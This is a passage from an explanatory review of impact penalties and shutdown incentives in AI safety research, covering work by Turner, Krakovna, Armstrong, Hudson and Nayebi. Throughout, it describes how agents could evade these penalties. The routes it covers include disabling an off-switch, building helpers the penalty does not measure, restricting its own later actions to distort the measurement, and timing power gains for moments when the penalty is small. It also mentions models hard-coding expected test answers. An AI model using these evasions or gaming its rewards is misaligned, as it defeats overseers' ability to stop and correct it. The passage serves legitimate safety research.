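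Lindner and colleagues also doubt that designers can safely find the right λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, as Turner and colleagues had suggested. The range of good values may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. The problem is worse in worlds where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. If moving around changes next month's weather, a penalty that counts every difference will either stop the agent from acting or be too weak to prevent a disaster.

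### Rewarding an agent for keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna's group then tried a different way of discouraging damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore add a reward for remaining able to do later tasks:

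extra reward = β × the average, over possible future tasks, of γ^n

Here n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the future task from its present state, and β sets how much future tasks count. The formula assumes a world without chance events. The agent receives the full amount when its current task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each step before then. In the simplest version, every state of the world is equally likely to be the goal of the future task.

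On its own, this reward encourages interference. In the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish off the belt because it could not do anything with the sushi once the customer had eaten it. The researchers fixed this by adding an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents pursue the future task's goal, and the agent gets the reward only when both have reached it. If the agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward becomes γ^max(n, n′). For example, if the reference agent needs 10 steps, an agent that needs 15 earns less than one that needs 10, but an agent that needs 4 earns the same.

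The method thus neither rewards nor penalizes the agent for becoming more capable than the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues show that in a world without chance events it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. They did not test it on an off-switch, but the formula suggests that the agent would disable the switch. If the reference agent shuts down and can never reach a goal, the extra reward is zero whatever the real agent does. That leaves only the task reward, which is higher if the agent disables the switch. Without a reference agent, the agent would have a stronger incentive to disable the switch, because it would earn extra reward for staying on.

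The method worked well in the tests they did run. One world, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, contained two coins to collect and two boxes in the way. An agent with no extra reward pushed both boxes into positions where they were permanently stuck. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state did the same, because collecting a coin had already made returning impossible. The future-task agent went around the boxes. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for the agent with no extra reward.

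The future-task method applies its baseline from the start of the episode, so the agent does close the door behind it on the way to the store. But this makes offsetting possible again. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues address this by rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that these continuing rewards give the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown.

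### What researchers have built since

Researchers still use both penalties that count gains and losses and penalties that count only losses. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a follow-up, extended AUP to larger simulated worlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses AUP's baseline but penalizes only negative changes, because its purpose is to prevent damage to the environment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the two-way penalty for language-model agents but apply it to overseers' scores instead of the agents' own abilities.

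Work on shutdown has moved toward treating the off-switch separately. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an objective with five terms in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The low-impact term is a version of AUP, while the higher-priority off-switch term penalizes any change in the expected chance that the switch will work. Nayebi proves that, in a simplified one-round game, an assistant that follows these priorities waits for a person's approval and leaves the switch alone. The off-switch term protects the switch directly, so the designer doesn't have to hope that a general penalty on changes in ability will be large enough.

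*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) handles a similar gridworld without penalizing gains. The agent must cross a square that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and it can first detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the direct path is worth 10 points if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it complies, while the detour is worth 9. Penalizing refusal makes the detour the best choice, and rewarding compliance can lead the agent to trigger requests on purpose. Hudson instead scores each path by what it would have earned had the agent refused, then adds a small bonus for complying. With a bonus of 0.1, complying scores 10.1 on the direct path and 9.1 after the detour, so the agent takes the direct path and complies with any request.

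The agent must receive this score as soon as it chooses, with no rewards afterward, or it would again have a reason to stay on. In Hudson's gridworld test, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by the standard method or with added rewards for accepting requests almost never did. An agent that accepts shutdown could still block a shutdown request by accident or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and Hudson suggests impact penalties such as AUP for those risks.

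The shutdown problem has no agreed solution. Under a rival proposal, the agent compares only futures in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it never gives anything up to run for longer. Hudson objects that such an agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares the agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off not having paid. He overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent overlooks that its actions affect how long it will run.

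AUP has another limit, whatever baseline it uses. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, not those of the people around it. Turner explained on AXRP that an agent's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. People can benefit from the options the agent keeps if they can still direct it, which is why the off-switch test matters more than the other four.

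In that interview, Turner said that AUP helps keep an agent correctable only "in somewhat narrow senses" and does little to stop it from manipulating people into leaving it on. He said that nobody should call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible. For very powerful systems, he worried less about broken vases than about an AI taking power from people, and he had begun to explore a penalty on large increases in an agent's ability to achieve its own goal.

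## The proposal to penalize an agent for getting better at its own goal

Turner had published a first version of that penalty in 2020, in *Attainable Utility Preservation: Scaling to Superhuman*, an essay on his website, TurnTrout. He was thinking of agents far more capable than the ones in the gridworlds. The original AUP penalty limited side effects in general, including trapped crates and broken vases, while this one targets only gains in power, which it measures by the agent's ability to achieve the goal it already has.

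### The conjecture behind the proposal

The change rests on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that if an agent's goal is not aligned with what people want, the best plan for reaching that goal will tend to be catastrophic, because the agent has reason to seek power. In the essay that introduces the conjecture, also on TurnTrout, he defines a catastrophe as something that destroys your ability to get what you want. Some events, such as an asteroid strike, would do this to people, trout and machines alike, whatever their goals. Turner thinks most human catastrophes are of this kind. Human values may be complicated and easy to get wrong, but people who still have energy, time and resources can usually build something they value.

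He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that no catastrophe has happened as long as people keep control of the future, because their long-term prospects remain reasonably good. The second is that realistic agents have a reason to take that control away only because they want power for their own goals. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, with identical reward functions that reward each agent for its own power. They still fight, because each could do more if the other did not hold the resources.

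Turner allows for exceptions to the conjecture. A goal that is best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal that values hurting people leads to catastrophe directly. An AI system might also mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war by accident. Such accidents don't refute the conjecture, which concerns what makes catastrophic plans attractive to an agent, but they limit how much safety it can guarantee. The conjecture also covers only a single capable AI acting in the real world or in something equally complex. It doesn't apply to the best possible tic-tac-toe player, which has nothing to take over, and Turner leaves aside the harm that might come from many people deploying similar agents.

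If the conjecture is right, an agent with no reason to gain power would generally have no reason to cause a catastrophe, and its designers would not need to describe what people value. In another essay on TurnTrout, Turner sums up the idea as an ordinary instruction, such as "make paperclips", followed by "but don't gain power". He imagines that an agent following it would find narrow ways to make paperclips more efficiently, without building lots of factories or copying itself. He accepts that the same restraint would hold back a well-meaning agent. For example, nobody could ask it to protect the world from dangerous AI systems, because that takes power too.

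### Replacing the auxiliary reward

To turn the instruction into a formula, Turner starts from a simple version of AUP with one auxiliary reward, Rᵢ. In every version that follows, the score is R(s, a) − λ × penalty, and only the penalty changes:

(1) penalty = |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary reward could be one point for every step that the agent is switched on. This is a good stand-in for power, because hoarding resources, dodging an immediate shutdown or taking over the world would each make the agent better able to survive. Turner thought the comparison would catch all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios if it also covered a week of waiting after each action.

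However, the agent wants power for its own goal, not for the survival reward, and a clever enough agent might become far better at that goal without any increase in its measured ability to survive. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that monitors its behavior. Whenever the agent acts as if it were pursuing the survival reward, the machine limits it to the level of survival it could have attained originally. The measure never rises, so the agent can gain as much power as it likes without being penalized. An agent that searches hard for high scores will find even contrived plans like this one if they score well.

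Turner's solution is to drop the auxiliary reward and use the agent's own reward in its place:

(2) penalty = |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

An agent whose goal is to make chairs cannot get better at making them without incurring this penalty, so the trick with the machine no longer works. One objection is that the agent maximizes its penalized score, not R, and might become much better at raising that score while appearing no better at raising R. Turner replies that the penalty only ever subtracts from R, so the attainable penalized score can never exceed the attainable R, and limiting R limits both. He notes that this limit is loose, because the attainable penalized score could still rise until it reached the attainable R.

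### Three repairs

Equation 2 has an obvious fault, which is that it penalizes ordinary work. Q(s, a) includes the reward for the present step. If the factory assistant finishes a chair today for one point, and tomorrow is just as able as if it had idled, equation 2 still counts the point as a gain. Turner therefore compares only what the agent could attain from the next step onward. Writing V(after a) for the attainable utility it can expect once it has taken action a, the penalty becomes

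(3) penalty = |V(after a) − V(after ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

The penalty no longer applies to reward that the agent collects immediately. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if nothing terrible can result from an agent collecting as much reward as it can in a single step.

The next repair concerns the scale. Turner doubts that equal gains in attainable utility are equally dangerous. If 1 is the most that an agent could ever attain, it might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, whereas getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. Yet the denominator in equation 3 grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which makes the penalty smaller just when it matters more. He divides instead by what one step of idleness would cost the agent:

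(4) penalty = |V(after a) − V(after ∅)| / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

If idling costs nothing, because it is already the best thing to do, the agent simply idles.

This scale also helps with delayed shutdown, where the one-step comparison failed in the off-switch experiment. The numerator is still close to zero, because the agent could block the shutdown one step later. But the denominator, the loss from one idle step, is also close to zero, so the ratio need not be small.

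Finally, Turner stops counting decreases:

(5) penalty = max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

An agent pursuing R already has a reason to keep its ability to get R, so it needs no extra penalty for losing it. Cautious plans often mean passing up the highest-reward option, and Turner did not want to penalize an agent for that. The proposal also no longer penalizes the agent for using up an opportunity that comes only once. He thought designers would not need to choose the do-nothing action carefully, because a random action would work as long as it did not systematically help the agent.

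### A takeover ten steps away

To see how equation 5 behaves, suppose an agent could take over the world in ten steps, the takeover would be worth 1,000 points, and the agent earns nothing along the way. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is now 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ = 348.7. After a useful step the takeover is nine steps away, and attainable utility is 387.4. After an idle step it is still 348.7, so the useful step gains 38.7. The value lost by idling is 348.7 − 0.9 × 348.7 = 34.9, and the penalty is 38.7/34.9 × λ, or about 1.11λ.

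Dividing by the loss from idling makes the penalty much larger. Under equation 3, the penalty for the same step would be only 38.7/313.8 × λ = 0.12λ. At the discount factor of 0.996 from the gridworld experiments, it would be 0.004λ under equation 3 and 1.004λ under equation 5. A far-sighted agent could therefore move gradually toward a takeover under equation 3 with almost no penalty.

The penalty is the same for a harmless project, such as designing a better chair, if it is also ten steps away and is the agent's best available plan. If the project is worth 1,000 points, all the numbers match those for the takeover. If it is worth 10, the gain and the loss from idling both shrink by a factor of 100, so the penalty is still 1.11λ. The penalty changes only if a more valuable plan is available. Suppose the agent could take over the world or complete the small project, but not both, and that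 working on the project brings the takeover no closer. The agent's attainable utility then depends on the takeover and stays at 348.7, so each step toward the project incurs no penalty.

| Step | Attainable utility afterward | After idling | Cost of idling | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward a takeover worth 1,000 | 387.4 | 348.7 | 34.9 | 1.11λ |
| Toward a harmless project worth 1,000, the best plan open | 387.4 | 348.7 | 34.9 | 1.11λ |
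| Toward a harmless project worth 10, the best plan open | 3.87 | 3.49 | 0.35 | 1.11λ |
| Toward the project worth 10, with the takeover also open | 348.7 | 348.7 | 34.9 | 0 |

The ten penalties on the way to the takeover, discounted like other rewards, total 7.24λ. The takeover is worth 348.7 points when discounted to the start, so the agent attempts it unless λ is above about 48. At λ = 50, the agent instead completes the small project, which incurs no penalty and earns a discounted 3.49 points, and this is roughly the behavior Turner wanted.

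But suppose better security then makes the takeover impossible. The small project is now the best plan available, but each step toward it loses the agent 55.6 points, so it stops working. The designers could get it working again by lowering λ below about 0.48, but at that setting the agent would attempt a takeover if one became possible again. The right penalty weight therefore depends on whether a takeover is possible, which the designers may not know.

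Turner still wanted designers to set λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent was useful. According to his earlier theorems, this avoids catastrophe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is sufficiently larger than the penalty for the most impactful reasonable plan, for example ten times larger. This condition is easily met when a takeover is possible and ordinary work does nothing to advance it, because ordinary work then incurs no penalty. That may be the usual situation for a superintelligent agent, the kind Turner had in mind. But much ordinary work does bring a takeover closer. An agent that earns money, learns chemistry or wins people's trust is better placed to carry out nearly any large plan, so it would incur the full penalty.

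One of the essay's readers found another weakness in the scale. If idling at some moment would forgo a lot of reward, the denominator is large and the penalty for gaining power is small. Suppose that for one step only, the agent in the example could instead collect a prize of 700 points that would end its run. Idling would then forgo 700 − 313.8 = 386.2 points, and the penalty for the step toward the takeover would fall from 1.11λ to 0.10λ. An agent might arrange such moments on purpose, giving up something valuable later so that it could gain power now with little penalty. Turner thought that limiting the size of rewards would help, and that reasonable plans would probably appear at λ values well above those at which catastrophic ones did. He also said that equation 5 was not safe enough to put into a highly capable AI.

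### What "without becoming more able" could mean

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, doubted that the idea behind the equations made sense. He asked how anyone could optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Optimizing for paperclips means acting over time so that there are as many paperclips as possible, and becoming more able to do so means acting now so that there can be more paperclips later. As far as Shah could see, the only actions that fit the first description but not the second are those that produce paperclips immediately. The closest he could get to an interpretation was "be short-sighted", which he thought would leave an AI system too limited to be useful.

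Turner answered with the example of a factory owner who tells Shah to make a lot of paperclips this month, but warns him that he will lose his job if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah could still think ahead, for instance by spotting and preventing likely problems. Turner also compared a plan to make ten paperclips a day with a plan to make ten a day while taking over the planet and running a conglomerate that could make millions but never does. Both plans have the same output, but only the second makes the planner more capable.

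Shah replied that the owner's instruction made sense only because it named two forbidden things he already understood. He asked whether he could repair broken machines, buy a new factory, make the workers stay longer, use propaganda to get other people to give him paperclips, or switch to a different source of steel that would reduce the defect rate. He was unsure which of these would count as increasing capacity, and he did not know what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions, but he still felt there was something to the idea and wanted to think about it more.

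Turner's examples support Shah's doubts. When he introduced the idea, the agent was supposed to make narrow improvements in efficiency. But in his factory example, the manager is fired for upgrading the machines.

Shah's questions have definite answers under Equation 5, but a factory owner would answer them differently. Suppose a machine that makes one paperclip a day has broken down and takes a day to repair. With γ = 0.9, attainable utility is 10 after the repair and 9 after a day of idling. The loss from idling is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. If running the machine is the best plan open to the agent, the penalty for the repair is 1/0.9 × λ, again 1.11λ. The penalty is the same for buying a new factory if that is the best plan, and for taking over the world if that is the best plan.

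Whenever the best available step brings no more immediate reward than idling, its penalty is λ/γ. (Turner describes the penalty as generally no more than λ, which is nearly right when γ is close to 1.) Shah had worked out much the same result for a world without chance events, in which rewards depend only on the state. He concluded that the penalties along the best plan would add up to infinity, so an agent could never follow it indefinitely. But he did not discount future penalties. If they are discounted like everything else in the score, they add up to λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or 11.1λ in the example, and a large enough reward can outweigh them. He is still right on the broader point that the penalty for following the best plan is the same whether or not the plan gains any power over people.

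Shah also tried the formula with a constant in place of the loss from idling, in a world that doesn't change when the agent does nothing. The penalty then in effect subtracts a fixed fraction of attainable utility at every later state, which discourages the agent from reaching good states in proportion to how good they are. He thought both versions had more in common with satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, and with quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best. He would rather use one of those because they are simpler.

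The worked example counts partly against Shah, because it shows that equation 5 does not always require short-sightedness. An agent that could take over can plan ten steps ahead and finish a modest project without penalty. But the equation still penalizes progress on the agent's best plan. If that plan is a takeover, the penalty discourages gaining power, but otherwise it may just discourage doing the job well.

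The penalty also depends on the length of a time step. If each step lasts a day, running a working machine earns a paperclip within the step and incurs no penalty. If each step lasts a second, the robot must first move its arm toward the wire. This earns nothing yet but brings the paperclip closer, so equation 5 penalizes it as a gain. Empowerment had a similar fault, since its value depended on how finely a programmer divided the agent's actions. When another reader raised the example of the robot arm, Turner agreed that it was strange to penalize an agent for moving toward its objective. By then he had come to think that penalizing an agent's average gain across goals gave it more sensible incentives, though he still hoped for a better way to penalize its gain at its own goal.

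Shah also objected that, under Turner's definition of impact, an agent that predicts perfectly would never gain power. Turner had defined an impact on an agent as a change in how much it expects to be able to get. If nothing happens by chance and the agent foresees everything, its expectations never change while it carries out its plan. A formula can avoid this problem by comparing the agent's prospects with what they would be after doing nothing for one step, but the result then depends on the comparison chosen. Turner said that he meant power in the intuitive sense, in which someone who makes a fortune has gained power even if the fortune was predictable. Shah answered that if intuition was enough, instructions like "be nice" or "do what I mean" would also count as solutions, though he granted that power might be easier than niceness to define without referring to people. After a private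 discussion, they recorded that Turner had been defending only the general idea, and that the idea's correctness should make people only slightly more hopeful about the formulas.

### The AI's ability and people's ability

Even a perfect measure of an agent's ability to pursue its own goal would not measure what designers need to protect, which is people's ability to pursue theirs. Shah's argument starts from Turner's definition of an impact on people as a change in what they are able to get. The AI's goal differs from theirs, or there would be no problem to solve. Equation 5 limits changes in the AI's ability to pursue its own goal, and it is not clear why that should keep people able to pursue theirs.

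The penalty can easily fail to match the harm an action does. If the factory assistant dumps varnish into the river, the town loses its drinking water, but the penalty is zero because the assistant's ability to make chairs hasn't changed. If it tunes a saw to waste less wood, it is penalized because its ability to make chairs has increased, even though nobody is worse off.

Krakovna gave a more alarming example of an AI that is rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If one of them escaped, it might kill most of the life on Earth. As long as the pandemic did not help the AI design more viruses, equation 5 would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. She was also unconvinced by the conjecture, because pandemics, accidental nuclear wars and extreme climate change do not require anyone to take over the world, and a superintelligent AI could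 set one off fairly easily. Similarly, the agent in the energy-grid example from Marklund and colleagues risks a disastrous blackout by loosening safety settings, even if people have not lost control first.

Krakovna also thought that Turner had discarded the most useful part of AUP. A random set of auxiliary rewards has a decent chance of covering outcomes that people care about, but an agent's own reward usually doesn't cover them, and a penalty would be unnecessary if it did. She added that the new version cannot prevent side effects even in principle, because it ignores decreases. She also said that combining the task reward with a penalty on the same reward would probably produce an agent that either did nothing or maximized the reward, depending on λ.

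Turner agreed that equation 5 would do badly on problems like broken vases and was the wrong tool for them. His concern was a superintelligent agent. He expected that a smart enough system would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. He therefore wanted to ensure that people kept that power. Random auxiliary rewards would not guarantee this, in his view, because such an agent could build a device that held all of them constant while it took over. The new penalty was meant to protect what people value only indirectly, by stopping the agent from gaining power, which the conjecture implied would be enough.

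The proposal therefore depends heavily on the conjecture that an AI with little power leaves people about as free to pursue their goals as they would be without it. Shah thought that keeping the AI's power low would probably work. But he did not believe that penalizing the AI for getting better at its own goal would keep its power low, unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing. Low power is also a better safeguard against deliberate takeovers than against harm in general. An agent that cannot overpower people can still poison their water, but they have a chance to notice and switch it off. If a virus escapes, they may do so too late.

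### The gridworld check and a later disclaimer

Turner tried equation 5 in the off-switch gridworld. An agent that uses equation 1 with one-step comparisons disables the switch whenever λ is at most 1, because its only sizable penalty is for ending the level. With equation 5, the agent disables the switch only when λ is at most 0.125. It is no longer penalized for finishing the level, but it is penalized for following the best route beforehand. If each step on that route adds a penalty of about λ, a threshold of 0.125 would fit a route with about eight such steps.

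This is an improvement, because the agent now leaves the switch alone over a wider range of penalty weights. But it is little evidence about power, because the agent passes this test by giving up on its goal, and an agent that avoided all useful work would pass too. Turner himself left open whether equation 5 would produce sensible, mild behavior in richer environments. Krakovna proposed a test that would help settle the question, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while also taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted to see the agent choose the first option, and not jump from the second to the third as λ increased.

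In the closing essay of the series, on TurnTrout, Turner still called the aim of achieving a goal without becoming more able to achieve it "conceptually simple and natural". But he saw a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula for it exists. None of his fixes had removed one known weakness, that an agent might escape the penalty by building a helper agent. He was not especially excited about using such penalties to restrain advanced AI, partly because competition would tempt developers to drop them. He valued the research mainly for clearing up confusion about what power and impact are.

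He later added a disclaimer to the top of several of these essays because they treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which he had come to see as a serious misconception about how AI works. He argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a network during training by strengthening some of its tendencies over others, and that the trained network need not pursue reward at all. A 2023 note limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, a common algorithm for training language models. These methods adjust a network according to how well its actions turned out, without using a model of the world to plan.

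Language models often earn reward in ways their developers did not intend, for example by writing the expected answers to a software test directly into the code. Turner responds in a later essay on TurnTrout that this does not overturn his view, because the models have found unintended solutions to their tasks, which is different from seeking reward for its own sake. A system would be seeking reward for its own sake if, for example, it searched for whatever input its reward model scored highest.

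The disclaimer undercuts one of Turner's main reasons for using the agent's own reward, though the arithmetic of equation 5 still holds for any agent that computes its attainable utility and plans to maximize the score. Turner had argued that designers could measure the relevant kind of power because they already know the agent's primary goal. But if training leaves a network with goals that differ from its reward function, designers no longer know its primary goal, and the network could get much better at achieving its goals without getting any better at earning the reward that equation 5 measures.

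## Whether the penalty still works when the agent can build other agents

A penalty on gains measures one agent's attainable utility, so it counts another machine's power only as far as that agent could use it. Suppose the factory assistant sets up a second system that also aims to make chairs, but keeps no way to give it orders. The second system may become very powerful while the assistant's own abilities do not change, in which case the penalty is zero.

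Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, raised this objection in a series of essays in early 2020. His opening example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, is a robot in a long corridor lined with teleporters. Once the robot reaches one, it can teleport from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach, so the penalty makes the robot zigzag down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter. If the robot can build a helper, the helper goes straight to a teleporter. In a comment on the essay, Turner called the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

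### The two buttons

Armstrong's fuller account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, uses a gridworld with two buttons. The agent earns a point the first time any robot steps on the blue one. The auxiliary reward is a point the first time any robot steps on the red one, which the agent has no task-related reason to press. From n moves away, the agent's attainable utility for the red button is

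V = γⁿ

The agent starts eight moves away, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.43. One move away, it would be 0.90. Armstrong begins with a penalty on gains alone, measured against a world in which the agent never acted:

penalty = max(V(now) − V(start), 0)

A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button, while a long, winding corridor stays at least eight moves away from the red button. If λ is high, the agent takes the long corridor, as its designer would want.

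But the agent can also build a helper from nearby parts, stay where it is, and let the helper take the short corridor.

| Situation | Attainable utility of the agent | Attainable utility of agent and helper together | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at the start, no helper | 0.43 | – | 0 |
| Agent one move from the red button, no helper | 0.90 | – | 0.47 |
| Agent at the start, independent helper one move from the red button | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |
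| Agent at the start, obedient helper one move from the red button | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

With an independent helper, the agent's attainable utility stays at 0.43 because the calculation switches only the agent's goal to the red button. The helper would keep heading for the blue one, so the agent would have to make all eight moves itself. If the helper took orders, the agent could tell it to step onto the red button, and the penalty would apply. The agent therefore avoids the penalty only by giving up some control.

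An obvious remedy is to add the helper's abilities to the measure, but then the designer has to define in advance what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent might do the same job with a boulder rolling down the corridor. Nobody can say what the boulder could attain if it "decided" to turn toward the red button, and the same may be true of a machine with fixed programming.

The penalty still discourages the helper from pressing the red button itself. If the helper headed for the button, the agent's attainable utility would rise, because the agent could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. But the penalty no longer discourages the helper from being able to press the button. That is a serious weakening, since penalizing gains was meant to work before an ability is used. AUP's own baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from now on, removes the remaining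 restriction too. Once the helper exists, the agent can match that baseline exactly by doing nothing, and it then incurs no further penalty whatever the helper does.

### Why the limit on losses survives

Armstrong's asymmetry result follows from a simple inequality. Let V(agent) be the most that the agent can attain given how the helper is programmed to respond, and V(pair) the most that the two could attain if both tried. The pair can always do what the agent would have done with the helper as programmed, so

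V(pair) ≥ V(agent)

If a penalty on losses keeps V(agent) from falling below the baseline, V(pair) can't fall below it either. But a penalty on gains that keeps V(agent) from rising doesn't limit how high V(pair) can rise. A helper therefore weakens the restriction on gaining ability while leaving the restriction on losing it in place, which is the opposite of what a designer would want if they feared an AI becoming too powerful.

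In another version of the gridworld, the agent can make a helper mobile only by giving up its own legs. It then can't reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls to zero and it incurs a penalty on losses. It can avoid this penalty if the helper obeys orders and stays close enough to the button. Penalizing losses therefore encourages the agent to build helpers it can command, whereas a penalty on gains would push it toward ones it can't.

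Full AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in attainable utility, so the agent needs a helper that it can command just enough to keep that utility at the baseline. Armstrong thinks this is quite feasible. If he were penalized for carrying cash, he could carry almost none and bring a bank card.

With more auxiliary rewards, the helper must satisfy more conditions. Armstrong replies that a capable agent also has more ways to satisfy them, and that the helper only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. His examples are small worlds he designed, and he has no proof that an agent could always find such a helper. The argument is most worrying for agents that plan better than their designers, and much less worrying for the agents in the 2018 and 2019 experiments, which could not build anything.

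He concludes that helpers undermine the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, which penalizes only losses. Naiff and Goel agree that helpers do not directly break a penalty on losses, but add that power does, because a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world drastically and still keep every ability that the penalty measures. For instance, if the factory assistant's helper took over the region's timber supply, the assistant could cut down a forest and still obtain as much wood as before.

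*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) contains a more hopeful prediction about penalties on losses. One example is an agent penalized for losing its ability to make electric cars. In an uncertain world with limited resources, such an agent should prefer to build helpers it can easily stop or redirect, because it might need them for something else. This fits Armstrong's finding about obedient helpers. This preference helps people only if they can still stop or redirect the first agent.

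### Turner's reply and Armstrong's answer

Turner hoped that equation 5, which measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, would remove the motive for building a helper. To keep this measure from rising, a helper would have to keep the agent from getting better at its goal, so he questioned why the agent would build one. He conceded that the agent might still build one to smooth out small changes in its ability that would otherwise add to the penalty.

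Armstrong answered that the comparison with inaction was still exploitable. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under equation 5 either, so the helper only has to avoid causing a penalty while the agent is building it. He imagined a helper that would hold the agent back for a turn if finished on time, but would start work immediately if finished a turn late. The agent's goal would then be met equally well whether the agent kept building or paused for a turn. Since the penalty depends on the difference between those two choices, it would be zero at each step of construction.

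Turner's agent idles when it loses nothing by idling, so Armstrong's example works only if a slightly better plan is available at the same moment. That isn't much protection, because an agent in a complicated world will usually have several good plans to choose from.

Armstrong then restated the objection without a helper. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do later, so an agent that can restrict its own later actions can change the measurement. In the world with two buttons, an agent that could stop itself from turning while it walked could take the short corridor without a penalty, because it would pass close to the red button but be unable to turn toward it. A helper just makes such restrictions easier to fine-tune.

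Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some other design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself. The problem had survived all his other repairs, which he took as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the ones he had fixed. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested dropping the comparison with inaction. But the formula does not distinguish helpers from humans, so the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal, as the reader recognized.

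### Ranking deference above low impact

Nayebi does not try to repair the measure. In his ranked objective, low impact has a smaller job, coming ahead only of the task. He enforces the order with weights:

score = α₁ × deference + α₂ × switch + α₃ × truth + α₄ × low impact + α₅ × task

Suppose the weights are 7 for deference, 5 for the switch term, 4 for truth, 3 for low impact and 1 for the task. Deference scores +1 if the assistant waits for a person's approval and −1 if it acts without it, so acting without approval loses 2 × 7 = 14 points. Truth ranges from −1 to +1, low impact from −1 to 0, and the task, in this example, from −1 to +1, so the assistant could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points on these by acting without approval. It can't gain anything on the switch term, because waiting already earns the maximum there. So it always does better to wait, however attractive the task is.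 This works only because the task reward has an upper limit.

The ranking matters for helpers because low impact no longer has to keep the agent under control by itself. A helper might still avoid the low-impact penalty, as it can with AUP. But in the multi-round version of Nayebi's game, the assistant asks a person for approval before creating a helper. The person can refuse, although approval helps only if they understand what the helper will do.

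Nayebi's definition of corrigibility for this game also requires that every helper accept shutdown, leave the off-switch alone and build only helpers that do the same. He proves that an assistant with perfectly learned objectives and perfect planning never acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. If learning and planning are imperfect, he proves an upper limit on the chance that the assistant does any of these. But the guarantee for helpers depends on his definition of creating one, which automatically gives the helper the same five objectives. The theorem therefore assumes that helpers inherit the objectives, and does not show that an agent free to write any program would choose to pass them on.

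The proof also requires the agent to care little about later rounds, because otherwise a large enough future reward could justify acting without approval now. Nayebi puts the limit at γ = 1/3 in his main example and suggests capping rewards if γ is higher, but his definitions imply a stricter limit. The safety margin for each term must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the maximum score. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, which is less than a quarter of that maximum because the three terms above it have larger weights. Without capped rewards, γ must therefore be below 1/9, so a reward two rounds away would count for less than 2 percent of its value.

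Even with capped rewards, the limit on the chance of failure rises quickly with the number of rounds, T, in proportion to

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

At γ = 0.9, this sum is about 340,000 for a hundred rounds. If errors are small enough to guarantee at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure in a single round, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of failure over a hundred rounds is at most about one in three. The true risk could be far lower.

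Nayebi also considers what happens if someone tampers with an agent and overwrites its objectives. He proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any given program, one can construct an agent that misbehaves exactly when that program stops, so a program that could always predict misbehavior would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. It is feasible, however, to check an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps, or to prove properties of helpers with a restricted design. This favors controlling which helpers an agent may create over certifying any helper it might invent. Nayebi describes his framework as a guide to what developers should measure, not a finished solution for today's language models.

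### What a penalty on gains can guarantee

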